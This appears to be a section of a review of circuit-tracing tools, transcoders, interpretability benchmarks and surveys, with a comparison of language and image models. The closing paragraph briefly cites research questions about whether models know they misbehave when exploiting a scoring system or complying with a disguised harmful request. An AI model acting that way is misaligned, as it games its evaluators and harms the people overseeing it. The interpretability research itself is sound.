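For text, the main program for drawing and testing attribution graphs is *circuit-tracer*, which participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released in 2025. Its main tutorial runs on a free cloud GPU, and anyone can make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything. Later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reported that users had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

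The main toolkit for images, *Prisma*, came out in April 2025. It gives access to the internal activations of more than 75 image and video transformers and includes over 80 trained sparse autoencoders. Its circuit tools cover ablation, feature circuits and the ACDC search, but the developers do not describe a program for attribution graphs.

Attribution graphs also need trained transcoders. The language rows below come from Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* documentation as of May 2026, in a version that another developer published from a copy of the code.

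| Model | Input | Size | Trained units | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | Text | 2 billion parameters | Per-layer transcoders; CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million features | circuit-tracer |
| Llama-3.2 | Text | 1 billion | Per-layer transcoders; CLT with 524,000 features | circuit-tracer |
| Qwen-3 | Text | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer transcoders | circuit-tracer |
| GPT-OSS | Text | 20 billion | CLT | circuit-tracer |
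| Gemma-3 | Text, and images in some sizes | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer transcoders | circuit-tracer |
| CLIP | Images | "Base" version, 768-dimensional activations | Transcoders and sparse autoencoders for every layer | Prisma |
| DINO | Images | "Base" version | Sparse autoencoders for every layer | Prisma |

Gemma-3 is a partial exception to the divide between text and images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traced how the 4-billion-parameter version processes images, but it used newly trained transcoders, and the demonstrations in *circuit-tracer* use only text.

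Researchers can also train their own units. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a library for language models, trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about a million features for Llama-3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. The recorded activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression. Prisma supports training transcoders for image models, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies CLTs to vision transformers, so there is no basic obstacle to using transcoders on images.

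Even for text, tools can exist without much published work that uses them. Draye and colleagues describe applications of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) as still limited and name only two: a study of several languages and a study of how GPT-2 compares years.

### What other groups found with the text tools

In the study of years, Goodfire researchers drew a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Some features were active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and these promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. The features were narrower than the parts in an earlier circuit for the same task, probably because transcoders are trained to keep few features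 active. The researchers suggest studying graphs for many starting years to get a more general picture.

Other groups reproduced some of the Haiku findings in smaller models. As in Haiku, asking Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, alongside a direct shortcut. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues says the mechanisms in small models are often less interesting, and that error nodes frequently interrupt the path being studied.

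It also describes one way transcoders can hide a general rule. Kantamneni and colleagues presented evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition show lookup features for particular combinations of numbers and do not seem to show this structure. Training a transcoder preserves information about the numbers but not the shape in which the model arranges them, so a graph could predict the right sums and still miss the helix. Researchers often find such structure by studying many related prompts together.

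### A shared benchmark for language-model circuits

Researchers often choose their own measure to test a new circuit method, which makes methods hard to compare. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardizes the tasks, models and measures. One of its two tracks covers circuits. Each example comes with a corrupted version, and researchers submit their results to a public leaderboard that scores them on hidden test examples.

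| Task | Approximate number of examples | Models scored |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 40,000 | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Addition and subtraction | 75,000 | Llama |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 260 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| School science questions, easy set | 5,000 | Gemma, Llama |
| School science questions, hard set | 2,500 | Llama |

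GPT-2 small appears only once because it correctly answers at most 10 per cent of the questions in the other tasks. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance.

The benchmark scores a method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. At each size it measures faithfulness on the scale that Rai and colleagues also used, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve and two scores:

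- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Zero is best.

Suppose faithfulness is 0.8 over half of the size range and 1.4 over the other half. CPR is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and CMD is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When a circuit outperforms the model, the excess raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD. CPR is therefore useful for finding parts that help with the task, while CMD is better for trying to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

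Both scores give little weight to small circuits, the ones a person could read. A method whose circuits failed completely with 2 per cent of the edges and succeeded completely with 5 per cent would still have a CMD of about 0.035, while random circuits score about 0.75. Small differences in CMD near zero can therefore matter a lot.

EAP-IG did best overall. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it had a CMD of 0.03, where lower is better. Patching every edge separately scored 0.02 there but 0.49 in Qwen, perhaps because Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this slower method.

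The model with the known circuit gives a more direct test, because researchers can check the edges a method ranks highest against that circuit. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81, random scores had 0.44, and patching every edge separately had only 0.28. This is one small artificial case, but a method that scores well on faithfulness can evidently pick the wrong edges.

In autumn 2025, a workshop held a competition on the same tasks and models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight circuit methods. No method was best on every measure. One team averaged the scores from several methods, which gave the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG). Another team dropped edges that helped on some examples of a task and hurt on others. This often gave a very low CMD, but on multiple-choice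 questions in Llama the CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

Neither the benchmark nor the competition includes an image task. Both score circuits for whole tasks, so a good result does not show that a method can explain a single answer. Dropping inconsistent edges might remove what distinguishes one prompt from another.

There seems to be no counterpart for image models. The closest is Żukowska and colleagues' comparison of their method with gradient methods that they describe as adapted from language research. They judged circuits by classification accuracy, whereas Kim and colleagues used several measures, including the share of the class score that a circuit preserved. Readers cannot rank the two methods from these results because the papers use different units and measures.

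### What the surveys count

No survey seems to have counted circuit studies by type of model, so there is no reliable figure for how much language models dominate. Existing counts cover either a wider field than circuit analysis or language models alone.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classed 46 per cent of the papers as having applications in computer vision, 26 per cent as having applications in language, and 19 per cent as covering mechanistic interpretability. The survey does not break that last share down by type of model. The figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 per cent of 25 checks. Explainability research as a whole was therefore applied more often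 to images than to language in those years, and any concentration on language is particular to mechanistic work or to later years.

*Modelpedia* (2026) reports a different result for 2025 papers at ICLR, one of the same conferences. Researchers analysed language and vision-language models by far the most, especially the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. But *Modelpedia* catalogues findings about models in general, not circuits. The two surveys can both be right, since *Modelpedia* counts the models that researchers analysed and the other survey counts fields of application.

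Surveys closer to circuit analysis tend to cover only language models, so they can't compare work on text with work on images. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) labels papers on large language models by the part of the model they study and the method they use. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) classifies 140 mechanistic papers about syntax in language models and reports that most analyse the model at a "global" level. Here "global" refers to large parts of a network, such as the residual stream, rather than to explanations that hold for all inputs. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, include vision transformers and record the type of model in each source, but their aim was to map the available tools.

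### Explanations for the concentration on language

Researchers have cited a shortage of tools and technical differences between text and images as reasons why circuit analysis is mostly done in language models. Shared test tasks and safety concerns may also contribute, though this is inferred from what researchers study and why.

*Prisma* says that mechanistic work on vision has lagged partly because researchers lacked accessible software and trained weights. Its developers have an interest in this explanation, since they built a toolkit to fill the gap, but the lists of supported models do support the claim of a shortage. Convenience also seems to affect which methods people use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods, and 53 per cent had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47 per cent because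 it was popular, and 29 per cent because it had rigorous research behind it. Most had used older methods that score the importance of inputs, so the survey is only indirect evidence about circuit analysis.

The shortage of tools could also be a result of the imbalance. Developers write software for the models that people already study, and the software then attracts more people to those models. If tools were the main obstacle, circuit studies of image models should have increased after Prisma came out. Several appeared in 2025 and 2026. Żukowska and colleagues adapted Prisma for their baselines, but most of the other studies may have been unrelated to it.

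Prisma's developers point out that a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and outputs a score for each possible next token. Image patches have no such vocabulary, and many vision models output a vector that needs further decoding. Ordinary image classifiers don't need this decoding step, because a trace can start from their class scores. Realistic corrupted images and labels for visual features also take more work to produce than their text equivalents, as the earlier sections describe. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) calls mechanistic work on multimodal models challenging because they fuse visual and verbal information.

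Sparse units may also be less sparse on images. Prisma's autoencoders for one version of CLIP have over 500 active features per patch, while comparable ones for GPT-2 small have 12 to 74 per token. The developers suggest that this is partly because CLIP divides an image into only about 50 patches, so each has to carry more information than one of the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can read. An image would then have about 25,000 active features per layer, roughly as many as a text of the maximum length for GPT-2. But researchers mostly trace short prompts, and a prompt of 20 tokens would have at most 1,480. If transcoders were equally dense, an unpruned graph for an image would start with about 17 times as many feature nodes per layer as one for such a prompt.

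This obstacle may not be permanent. The developers think training methods designed for text could be part of the cause. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used transcoders that keep only 48 features per token, although forcing the number this low has drawbacks. Prisma's autoencoders limited to 64 or 128 features still had some features that each responded to unrelated things. Żukowska and colleagues avoided the problem by tracing heads and MLP blocks instead of features. Image circuits are therefore harder to describe in terms of features, but they can still be traced.

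Shared tasks are useful because language researchers return to them often. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic for their benchmark because others had already studied both extensively, so a newcomer can compare results on them with years of earlier work. They added less familiar tasks because repeated work on the same few can produce methods that suit only those. Image researchers have common datasets but no agreed set of circuit tasks with corrupted inputs and scores. *Modelpedia* found that they rely heavily on two datasets, ImageNet and COCO, while language researchers use a much wider range.

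Concern about safety probably also draws researchers to language models, but the evidence is about their motives and doesn't show how many would otherwise have chosen image models. Sawant and Krejčí argue that training a model to behave well does not guarantee that its reasoning is safe, which makes it more important to understand its internal mechanisms. In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues ask whether models really plan, and whether they know they are misbehaving when they exploit a scoring system or comply with a disguised harmful request. These questions are mainly about systems that write text, and several of the researchers work for companies that build them. But most of the group behind the original vision circuits also worked at an AI company, so working for one does not by itself lead researchers to language.
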